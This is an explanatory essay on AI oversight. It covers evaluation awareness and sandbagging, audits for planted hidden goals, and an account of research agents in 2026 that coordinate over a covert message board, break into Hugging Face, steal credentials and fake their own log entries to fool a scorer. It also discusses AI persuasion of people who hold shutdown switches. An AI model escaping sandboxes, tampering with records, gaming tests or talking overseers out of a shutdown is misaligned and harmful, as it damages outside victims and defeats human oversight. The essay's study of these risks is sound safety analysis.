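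Developers usually measure evaluation awareness by reading a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering, and counting how often it mentions being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports such counts for Astra, then OpenAI's most capable broadly released model, and for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to its coding agents and had each model redo the last step of each task in a simulation.

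Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of these simulated tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original work, which came from a mix of models. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system, in 34 of Astra's tasks, 53 per cent fewer than Sol's 73.

Astra might have behaved better because it recognised more of the tests. OpenAI checked this by leaving out every task in which either model had mentioned being tested, and Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags. This is fairly good evidence that stated awareness of being tested does not explain the improvement, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

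Tests designed to provoke deception produced much higher rates. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6 per cent. In one of Apollo's tasks, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. In answer to some follow-up questions, Astra repeated its false claims to a person or did not correct them. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about whether it was aligned, because it showed so much awareness of being evaluated and the testing lasted only three days.

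Evaluation awareness also makes bad behaviour harder to interpret. In simulated cybersecurity exercises run by AISI, Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often considered whether the exercise was a simulation. AISI does not yet know whether Astra attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nothing was real. If so, the attacks would be weaker evidence of how it would behave in a real setting. AISI also notes that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their instructions.

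Counting mentions of a test works only while models write down what they notice. If a later model mentions tests less often, it might be less aware of them, or it might only be writing less about them. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better able to control what it wrote there. When told to underperform on tests, Astra could do so without the monitors detecting it. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and Astra broke fewer restrictions than Sol overall. But OpenAI warns that if models' reasoning keeps getting harder to monitor in future generations, it would probably soon have much less confidence in its current systems for detecting misbehaviour.

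### Whether a planted goal is easier to find

Researchers planted all the hidden goals in these games, and a goal that a capable model developed by itself might be much harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues accept this possibility. They cite evidence that narrow extra training changes a small and readable part of a model's internal activity, whereas a goal that emerged during ordinary training might be spread more widely. The investigator in their experiment also knew that each model had something to hide, while a real auditor would not know whether to keep looking. The models with planted goals also didn't study their investigators or change tactics during an audit, as a capable model with its own reason to hide might.

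The bias could also run the other way. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model deliberately trained to fool its examiners may be harder to catch than one whose sandbagging arose by accident. A model with an accidental goal might have to plan its deception in its chain of thought, where a monitor could read it, while a model trained to deceive would not need to plan. Experts would also not have spent months training the accidental model to hide its goal. Taylor and colleagues leave both possibilities open, since a model that reasoned about its strategy might also resist investigation more skilfully.

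Auditing tools have found some behaviour that nobody planted. One of Anthropic's agents found that Claude Opus 4 tended to drift into what the company called a "spiritual bliss" state. This answers the complaint that the tools find only what researchers have put there, but Claude had no apparent reason to hide the tendency.

Auditing tools have improved, as the rise from 13 to 42 per cent shows, and more capable AI investigators may make fewer of the mistakes described above. The usual reply to the objection is that the tools will keep improving along with the models. But in the *AuditBench* experiment, the best tools helped mainly with the easier models. On the hardest type, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and 9 of the 12 made the investigator less successful. The advances that produce better investigators may also make models better at hiding.

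Marks told VentureBeat that if skilled auditors searched a model and found no hidden goal, that would give some assurance. The *AuditBench* rates allow a rough estimate of how much, assuming that one model in ten has a hidden goal and that auditors never make a false accusation. If auditors find hidden goals 58 per cent of the time, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance that a model has one from 10 per cent to about 4.5 per cent. At the 22.2 per cent rate for the hardest models, the chance falls only to about 8 per cent.

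The investigators would keep some of their advantages even against a much more capable AI. As long as people control the computers it runs on, they can examine its internal activity without its consent, but they may not understand what they see.

Developers may not always need to identify a sandbagging model in order to correct it. In the sandbagging game, training on a single correct answer to a test question made both sandbaggers show their full ability, even though the auditors had trouble telling which models were sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use this training to remove possible sandbagging before relying on a test. They caution that their models may have been easier to correct than ones that sandbagged for reasons of their own. The method also needs questions with known answers, which developers have when testing a model's chemistry knowledge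 but not when testing whether it means what it says.

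## The AI agent break-ins of 2026 and how long they went unnoticed

The auditors in those experiments knew that a model might be hiding something. Staff at OpenAI had no such warning in July 2026, when about 1,200 of the company's agents exchanged messages over an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents made little effort to hide from people and described their actions in their chains of thought, but OpenAI still took nine days to find out that its own agents had broken into another company.

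The *detection lag* is the time between an AI's unauthorised act and a responsible person learning of it. It shows how well people recognise a threat when they are not looking for one. It also affects whether they can counter the threat, because an agent can use the time to collect passwords, open new routes to the internet or attack somebody else.

### An exam with impossible questions

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each received a piece of software with a known flaw and had to use it to retrieve a *flag*, a string of data that proves the break-in worked. OpenAI uses such tests to measure how much damage a model could do, so it had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It kept the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access, but let them fetch ordinary software packages from an internal store that ran on Artifactory.

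Many of the tasks had no solution. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI had trained the main model, a research prototype never meant for release, to be persistent and to work with other agents. When it met tasks that it could not do, it started looking for other ways to pass. Agents that could reason for longer were more likely to end up on the message channel.

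The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It attributes about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack to the prototype and about 5 per cent to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which took no part in the attack.

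### Signals that OpenAI's staff saw before the attack

By then, the agents had been leaving each other notes for two months. On 12 May, during training, an agent that could not reach a file it needed left a note in the package store asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found the notes and added their own, and by 26 May they were using the store to reach the internet. At about that time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using this message board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access.

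On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day because something was probing machines on the internal network. The staff who responded traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The agents then sent the store so much traffic that it crashed late on 4 July. Responders investigated on 5 July and found a user account that nobody at OpenAI had created, along with software that let the agents run commands. They took the store offline, rebuilt it, blocked the route the agents had used and told the product's developer about the flaw. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July and had a new message board later that day.

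People therefore saw part of the problem in late May, on 27 June and again on 5 July. They treated it mainly as a fault in the package store and repaired it. The repair closed one route to the internet but did little about the agents' tendency to look for others. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not realise that the message board existed or what it meant.

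None of this required a clever disguise. OpenAI's responders correctly identified which test the activity came from, but knowing this may have made it seem less serious, since agents in a hacking test are expected to try to break into things.

### From a message board to another company's servers

Within hours of setting up the main board, on the evening of 8 July, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have just submitted it, but they had read the paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also read their records to check that they had used the intended flaw. The agents spent the next few days trying to get past this check, which OpenAI was not running.

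The agents organised this work on a large scale, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. One agent handed its notes to a successor with a bigger computing budget, and the successor assigned jobs to hundreds of others. Agents took charge of separate projects, vetoed each other's plans and persuaded agents near the end of their runs to try risky experiments.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects. On 10 July, an agent found working passwords to Hugging Face accounts exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July, an agent used a specially prepared dataset to make one of Hugging Face's servers reveal private information. By that afternoon, agents were running their own commands on the company's servers. They eventually ran commands on 41 of the machines that process datasets, and they downloaded four private collections of source code.

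Once the first method worked, most of the established agents soon joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and more than 90 per cent of them took part, though some may have done so only briefly.

Nobody has fully explained why the attack faded. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that an AI analysis identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended their runs, but they don't know what it was. Nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI stopped the coordinators because of the attack. The remaining agents carried on until Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

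In one of the last attempts, an agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code and described it as a temporary diagnostic. Hugging Face never merged the change into its software, but submitting it had already triggered an automatic process that ran the agent's code and contacted an outside address.

### The victim found out before the operator

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within about two days. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that an autonomous AI agent system carried out the attack from start to finish, and that the company detected and analysed it largely with its own AI. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's analysis, which reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Staff used a freely available AI model to decode most of the commands the agents had encrypted.

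After reading the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had taken any of OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet suspect that the intruder was its own AI agent.

Meanwhile, agents had gone back to attacking OpenAI's systems. They regained administrator control of the package store on 13 July. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys and tools that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to get in again. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 that day, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours:

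- agents stole credentials and used them to read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to OpenAI's own monitoring tool
- they took control of one of the machines underneath the package store and created a new administrator account
- three minutes before the shutdown began, one of them retrieved a flag in the way the test had intended.

OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July. Its responders found Hugging Face passwords among the files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its role when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled the passwords. Hugging Face had also seen the address of OpenAI's package store during its own investigation. OpenAI announced the findings on 21 July. Hugging Face had contacted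 the FBI by the time OpenAI realised what had happened, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

Hugging Face, the victim, had some advantages over OpenAI in noticing the break-in. A stranger running commands on a company's servers is clearly an intruder, but an agent running commands inside a hacking test may be doing its job. Hugging Face also only had to recognise that someone had broken in, while OpenAI had to connect events at two companies. But OpenAI had far better evidence in the agents' written reasoning, where one agent had noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

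Even after OpenAI knew which models to look for, it took time to find all of them. On 23 July it reported that it had shut down everything running on that family of research models, but on 29 July it found and stopped another version.

### The monitor that was not running

OpenAI was already monitoring some chains of thought, but it had focused on its staff's everyday use of coding agents and given less attention to research such as this test. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

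That claim is plausible because the agents were so open about what they were doing. But the company concerned made it with hindsight, about a monitor it had since revised. An alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it. On 27 June an alert reached the right people, who linked it to the right test but let the test continue.

OpenAI's new procedure addresses this weakness. It expects teams that receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so they no longer have to be convinced of a danger before they act. But the rule will interrupt harmless work, and managers may be tempted to relax it after enough false alarms. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop tests automatically when nobody answers an alert.

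Much of the delay in detection was therefore due to carelessness or poor organisation, which a company can correct. This makes the incident weaker evidence about a future in which companies monitor every agent closely. But such monitoring depends on agents continuing to write down their intentions, and Astra was already less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating.

### What the agents were after

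OpenAI at first said the models were trying to steal answers. It explained that they had worked out that Hugging Face held the solutions to the test (Fortune, 2026). Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that most agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents already had a way to calculate the flags, and many were confident that their own tasks were impossible.

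The evidence for this is good but not conclusive. An AI reviewed 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified the main motive as understanding the scorer for about 60 of them, and as finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. OpenAI's report, published the same day as theirs, still describes the agents as looking for solutions.

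The difference matters for recognition because someone who steals an exam paper may stop after getting it, whereas these agents tried to control how they would be judged, which led them to tamper with the records an investigator would later read. At least 20 per cent of the agents in the sample showed a clear interest in doing so. They developed a method that made a record show one command while the computer ran another, and used it in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records that Wijk and colleagues examined.

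All the faked entries the investigators found were small and obvious trials. The agents' stated purpose was to deceive the automatic scorer, and they very rarely reasoned about deceiving people. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, but Wijk and colleagues found false entries in the records OpenAI gave them. Both could be true if the monitors use different logs, but an investigator would want to know which logs an agent could alter.

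One agent decided the attack was malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher from a hacked account, on the grounds that it would manipulate a real person. More often, an agent noted such an objection and went ahead anyway. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

No agent told a human, and a search of all the records found only between three and six cases in which an agent considered it. Some decided that reporting was not their task, and others saw no obvious way to do it and did not look for one. This is a bad sign for LeCun's hope that friendly AIs will protect people from hostile ones, at least if the AIs come from the same developer. Nearly all the agents were copies of two models, so most were likely to share any fault found in one. Hugging Face's experience supports LeCun better, since its staff relied on AI unconnected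 to the attackers.

### What the outside investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI agreed seven questions with them and set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the first message boards in May and the attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Their investigation also did not cover how well OpenAI had responded or how training had produced the behaviour.

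OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, but the investigators say the report discloses every removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing credits. They acknowledge that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

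What the investigators found depended heavily on their access. After two visits they had about 285 agents' records, which covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. They said so in their draft, and OpenAI invited them back and supplied about 1,200 records, some of which they already had. On this third visit they first learned that agents had successfully faked entries, one of their most important findings, which they would have missed if the inquiry had ended a week earlier. They then picked 100 messages at random from the board and traced 93 of them to the exact action that had produced them, which is strong evidence that the final set of records was nearly complete.

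They could not read all the records themselves, because many ran to millions of words or word fragments. They gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes, including one that left a large amount of data out of an early chart. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's misleading description of some malicious code was a deception.

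Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, says in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that they do not believe Sol deceived them, but have no way to confirm this. Hugging Face's logs and OpenAI's timeline independently confirm that the attack took place and when, so these main facts do not depend on Sol's account alone. The evidence is weaker for the agents' motives and for the finding that they hardly ever tried to deceive people, because both depend on Sol's reading of other agents' reasoning.

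This problem will probably get worse. A larger group of agents would produce more records than people could read, so investigators would depend even more on AI to tell them what other AIs had done.

### How long each act went unnoticed

The dates in OpenAI's report make it possible to measure several detection lags. Wijk and colleagues give the date when the investigators found the faked records.

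| Unauthorised act | Date | Who noticed | When | Lag | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents start a message board during training | 12 May | An internal OpenAI team | About 26 May | About 2 weeks | August |
| Agents take administrator control of the package store | 26 June | OpenAI's responders, after a crash | 5 July | 9 days | August |
| Agents put their own file in place of a trusted one in the store | 9 July | OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown | August |
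| Agents fake entries in their own records | 9 July | Outside investigators | 15–16 August | About 5 weeks | 26 August |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face | By 13 July | About 2 days | 16 July |
| The same break-in, traced to OpenAI's agents | 11 July | OpenAI, with Hugging Face's help | 20 July | 9 days | 21 July |
| Agents take control of the rebuilt store | 13 July | OpenAI, after an automatic alert | 19–20 July | 6–7 days | August |

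Detection was fastest when the agents attacked somebody else and slowest when they altered the evidence. The figure for the faked records may be too high, because someone at OpenAI could have noticed them before the outside investigators did. The figure for the package store in June depends on what counts as noticing. Staff knew within a day that agents were probing the network, but took another eight days to discover that the agents had administrator control.

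Every row comes from one company and one connected series of events, so the table cannot show what is typical of the industry. Other developers have had problems too. The Decoder reports that METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. For the report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Some of the agents escaped their sandboxes, invented results or tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic has separately reported agents that escaped to cheat on tasks.

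Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents also improvised message boards, and refer to an incident report by AISI on unsanctioned behaviour in its cyber tests. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI revealed another case on 20 July, in which it had paused an unreleased model after the model escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

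A more basic flaw is that a list of known incidents includes only those that somebody noticed. This *selection effect* makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose that 100 break-ins begin on the same day, and that people notice half of them after 10 days and the other half after 300. A table compiled on day 100 would list only the first 50, all with a lag of 10 days, although the average for all 100 would be 155 days.

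The known acts also tended to be easy to notice. Agents crashed a server, probed a network, made unusual requests and used stolen passwords on another company's machines. An agent that copied one file and then did nothing might have gone unnoticed. Because of this selection effect, a short average lag among known cases is no reason to be reassured about unknown ones, though the effect does not show that such quiet cases exist or how many there are.

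Searching old records is one way to reduce the problem. After the attack, OpenAI used its latest methods to review millions of past runs and found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing had increased over the training that contributed to the prototype. The training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour. In one exercise, an agent that had to recreate a hidden program found a way to copy the original and received full credit. People learned about much of this only because the attack had prompted them to look.

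### A warning shot, or a badly run test

Cotra, speaking for herself and not for METR, regards the attack as a major warning shot, and possibly the last clear one. She thinks it went more than halfway towards an AI takeover, compared with the best-known cheating of six months earlier, in which single agents altered a test or looked up an answer. She expects that within another six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer models, disable the monitoring, and gain more control as the company handed over more of its work. She told Axios that relying on better sandboxes alone is a "losing battle", because more capable agents with the same motives would keep looking for holes.

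Cotra's six-month forecast is only about the hidden operation, not a takeover. One reader pointed out that most of the usual routes to a takeover, such as advanced nanotechnology or a robot coup, would not be available within six months, which is a good reply to anyone who expects a takeover by then but does not address her forecast. Her later steps require companies to keep supplying computing power to a compromised system without noticing, and governments to become dependent on it. Each step would give people another chance to intervene, although the checks could fail together if the agents had corrupted the monitoring that all the checks relied on.

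Another reader asked why OpenAI had not run the test on an isolated machine. OpenAI could have removed the shared package store, and has since done so. On this view, the incident shows poor security more than a dangerous new kind of AI. But companies cannot isolate every agent, because many useful ones need packages, websites or other agents. The agents in this incident also found new flaws in software that OpenAI had believed was safe enough for the purpose.

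OpenAI calls the incident an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Its follow-up tests partly support this. Giving models the instructions and tools that accompany its public products could reduce their tendency to compromise outside systems more than a hundredfold. These results are early, though, and come from simulations that models may recognise as tests. "Outlier" is also a poor description, given OpenAI's own evidence that agents had been building message boards since May and that the underlying habits had grown during training.

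One reader raised a third objection, suggesting that talk of rogue agents is misleading when the systems were simply trying very hard to finish a task and had found communication and concealment useful for it. This describes the agents well, and they were far from the worst case. None of the evidence shows them pursuing a lasting plan against humanity. They were trying to pass an exam, they aimed their deceptions at a scoring program, and many risked failing their own task to help the others.

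That offers only limited reassurance, because these agents sought access and resources even for the sake of a test score, as instrumental convergence predicts. They also kept a project going for longer than any one agent lasted. The founder of the message board passed its notes to a successor, and a different model used keys that earlier agents had left in the package store. Even agents of the kind Grace describes, which care only about this week's task, could therefore sustain a long project together.

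The agents had no plan against people and were hardly trying to avoid human attention, yet they went unidentified for nine days after attacking another company. Agents that were trying to avoid attention would probably have gone unidentified for longer under the same monitoring. OpenAI has since changed that monitoring, pausing some of its work while it did so, and people may watch the next group of agents more closely.

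## Experiments on whether people can resist an AI's persuasion

The agents that attacked Hugging Face hardly tried to influence people. A more capable AI might, because it could avoid being shut down by persuading whoever controls the off-switch not to use it.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, told CNN in September 2026 that kill switches would not work in the long run, because a superintelligence would be much better than people at persuasion and could talk "the people in charge of the switch" out of using it, as Business Today reported. The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026) says he made the remark in the week that US senators clashed over a bill to require such switches. Hogg's *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’* (2023) had already reported the same prediction from him. In July 2025, in.gr's *«Δεν υπάρχει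 κόκκινο κουμπί»* (2025) quoted him using the example of Donald Trump, who he said persuaded other people to storm the Capitol without doing so himself.

Hinton infers that an AI that persuades better than people do could persuade the people who control its off switch. Researchers now have good evidence that AI is more persuasive than people, at least in written conversation, but very little evidence on whether it can persuade people who are guarding something and expect it to try.

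### AI against debating champions and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct comparison of AI and human persuaders. Between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations, each with either an AI or a human persuader. The AIs were versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, debaters from world championships and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

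In the first three of the four experiments, people rated their agreement with one of ten positions on UK policy, using scales from 0 to 100. They then talked with a partner for a median of 14 minutes and rated the position again. The researchers did not tell them whether the partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, which showed how much ratings would have changed anyway.

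Compared with that control group, the AIs moved attitudes by an average of 13.9 points in the first two experiments. The debaters moved them 6.0 points less, although they had chosen their issues, researched them in advance, practised on real participants and could win bonuses of £1,000. In the third experiment, the canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, moved attitudes by 6.9 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 5.4 to 8.5. The AIs moved attitudes 5.9 points more than the canvassers did (95 per cent confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5).

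Averages may not show how many people changed sides. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

The fourth experiment measured donations to the charity Save the Children. Hackenburg and colleagues chose it to give the canvassers their best chance, because the canvassing firm had raised more than £800,000 for it between 2016 and 2023. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it. Compared with the control group, people gave 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser and 21.3 pence more after talking to Claude Opus 4.6, a difference of 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1).

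Most of these effects wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AIs' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

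### Why the AI won

The AIs wrote far more than the humans and replied almost at once. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether these differences mattered by making some AIs match the debaters' typical message length and reply time. They also gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at key moments.

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before each message | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
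|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| AI held to human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | – |

At human speed, the AI did no better than a coached debater. Its advantage seems to come from making more claims. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and a restricted one made about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion very well for both humans and AIs, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People could hardly tell accurate claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's feeling that their partner had lied or made things up.

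This makes it harder to spot a manipulative AI by its falsehoods. The AIs won by doing more of what already works for human persuaders, and the experiment gives no sign of a secret technique for controlling listeners' minds.

### Changing an opinion and breaking a commitment

A participant who moved from 40 to 54 on a question about housing or tax had not promised to stay at 40 and lost nothing by moving. But someone who has committed to shutting down an AI under certain conditions has decided in advance not to treat its arguments as a reason to change course. She can find an argument clever, fail to answer it and still shut the AI down.

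Suppose her resolve could be measured on the same scale, that it starts at 95, and that she gives way if it falls below 50. The average effect in the experiment would lower it to about 81, so she would still act. Real resolve may not behave like a survey answer, and some people would move much further than average, but an average shift of 14 points falls far short of controlling what someone does.

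But it is easier for an AI to change her beliefs about the facts than to change her commitment. If she has promised to shut down a dangerous AI, it could tell her that the alert came from a faulty sensor and that a hospital depends on the server. If she believes this, she can leave the AI running and feel that she has kept her promise. Hinton's scenario also requires her only to do nothing for as long as the AI needs, so a persuasive effect that fades within months could still last long enough if the AI needs only an afternoon.

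OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts helps staff resist an AI's persuasion. Doubt leads to a pause, so to prevent one, an AI would have to convince staff within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

### The AI-box games

In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to test whether a person's firm refusal could withstand persuasion. People had told him that a dangerous AI could be kept in sealed hardware with only a text channel to its programmers, and that nothing it typed could make them release it. He offered to play the AI in a private chat and pay the other player, the *gatekeeper*, if he failed to persuade them to let him out.

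The rules that Yudkowsky wrote down after the second game favour the gatekeeper in some ways:

- The gatekeeper can resolve beforehand never to give in, and can refuse without a reason or drop out of character.
- The AI player cannot offer real money or make real threats.
- The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so a trick does not count.

But the gatekeeper has to keep talking for at least two hours and cannot consult friends or a committee. The AI player also decides the results of any test inside the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say it has provided one that works. Neither player may reveal what was said unless both agree.

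Yudkowsky played the AI-box game against Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and against David McFadzean that July for $20. He won the first game, according to *AI-Box Experiment*, and the usual account is that he also won the second. Strangers then offered to play him for thousands of dollars. In a passage quoted in *AI-box experiment*, he says he played three more games, won one, lost two, and stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

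Other people have since played the game. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, a user called Tuxedage reported two wins, one as the gatekeeper and one as the AI, and proposed changes to the rules. Another player described losing as the gatekeeper in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper*.

Readers found the early results hard to believe. A commenter quoted in Yudkowsky's later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible*, pointed out that a gatekeeper could type "No" every few minutes while reading other web pages. Yudkowsky kept the exchanges secret because he reasoned that sceptics who read the winning argument would say it wouldn't have worked on them. But the secrecy prevents anyone from checking why the gatekeepers gave in. They may have met an argument that would work on a real guard. They may equally have let the AI out because they enjoyed the story or thought a surprising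 result would make people take AI risk seriously. Neither of these motives would exist with a real AI.

The sample is also tiny. If Yudkowsky won three of his five games, the 95 per cent confidence interval for his success rate runs from about 15 to 95 per cent, even assuming his opponents were a random sample of gatekeepers. But he picked them partly because they said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

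These experiments count against the very strong claim that a person who has resolved to refuse can never be persuaded, since a human persuaded such a person in two hours. They provide much less evidence about whether a trained guard could be persuaded if she had something real to lose and could end the conversation at any time.

### Whether warnings help

Later experiments have tested ways to make people harder to persuade, and a plain warning works surprisingly well. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking to a chatbot about politics, some participants read a short notice that AI models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate and may present one side of an issue. The notice reduced the change in their attitudes by 48 per cent (interval 37 to 60). Telling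 people which side the chatbot would argue had no detectable additional effect.

The warnings halved the chatbots' effect, but the pooled reduction was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale because the chatbots had not moved people very far to begin with. The work has not yet been peer reviewed, and Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently when an AI is trying to change a factual belief, which is probably what an AI would try with someone who could switch it off.

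The content of the warning seems to matter. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people saw one of two disclosure cards, identical except that one also revealed the chatbot's persuasive purpose and methods. That extra information reduced persuasion by 6.8 points (interval 4.4 to 9.3), and the estimated effect was in the same direction on all 60 policy issues. People who knew the purpose argued back more and found the chatbot colder. By contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. Knowing that she is talking to an AI may therefore do little to protect an operator unless she also suspects that it is trying to influence her.

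Shoppers were harder to protect from an AI's persuasion. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes a chatbot that steered people towards sponsored products. When the researchers told people in advance that it would promote some products, and labelled those products "Sponsored", 55.5 per cent still chose one. That was 5.7 percentage points fewer than without the warning, which was not a statistically significant difference. Perhaps people saw no harm in a sponsored product that they liked anyway.

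In the same experiment, the chatbot's success rate dropped to 40.7 per cent when the researchers told it to hide its persuasive intent. This is somewhat reassuring, because a misaligned AI would have to be subtle to get round a warning, and today's models, at least, seem to lose some persuasive power when they have to be subtle.

### Training and group decisions

Training might do more than a notice. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes to build resistance to AI by *inoculation*, which exposes people to weakened examples of manipulation so that they recognise it later. The method has a good record against ordinary misinformation. One meta-analysis found that it also helped people resist arguments that the training had not covered, and one field experiment showed 90-second inoculation videos to about 5.4 million YouTube users. But this evidence is about fixed messages from human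 propagandists, whereas a chatbot can drop a tactic that the listener has recognised and try another.

Nobody seems to have properly tested the obvious safeguard of giving the decision to a group. Yudkowsky listed a committee of gatekeepers as a possible variant in 2002 and left it for others to try. The nearest recent work, *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), tested groups of AI advisers instead of groups of people. People who consulted a small panel of AIs made more accurate decisions than people who consulted one, but larger panels didn't improve accuracy further. A second opinion from an independent AI might therefore help an operator, as long as the panel doesn't just pressure her into agreeing.

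How well a group protects the switch depends on its voting rule. Suppose five people guard it, and the AI has the same independent chance of talking each of them out of a shutdown. The last three columns show the AI's chance of staying on.

| Rule for a shutdown | People the AI must convince | If its chance with each is 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one person can order it | All five | 0.03% | 3% | 33% |
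| Three must agree | Three | 6% | 50% | 94% |
| All five must agree | One | 67% | 97% | 99.97% |

Requiring unanimous agreement before an expensive shutdown would help an AI avoid being shut down, because it would need to persuade only one person to object. Unanimity is the safe rule for releasing an AI or giving it new powers, since each extra signatory is another person it must convince. Assuming that people judge independently is as optimistic here as it was for the checkpoints, because an argument that works on one engineer will often work on the next. Letting anyone order a shutdown will also cause more false alarms, so deciding who has that authority, a question Hall raises in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, partly means deciding how many needless shutdowns a company will accept.

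### The case for a ceiling

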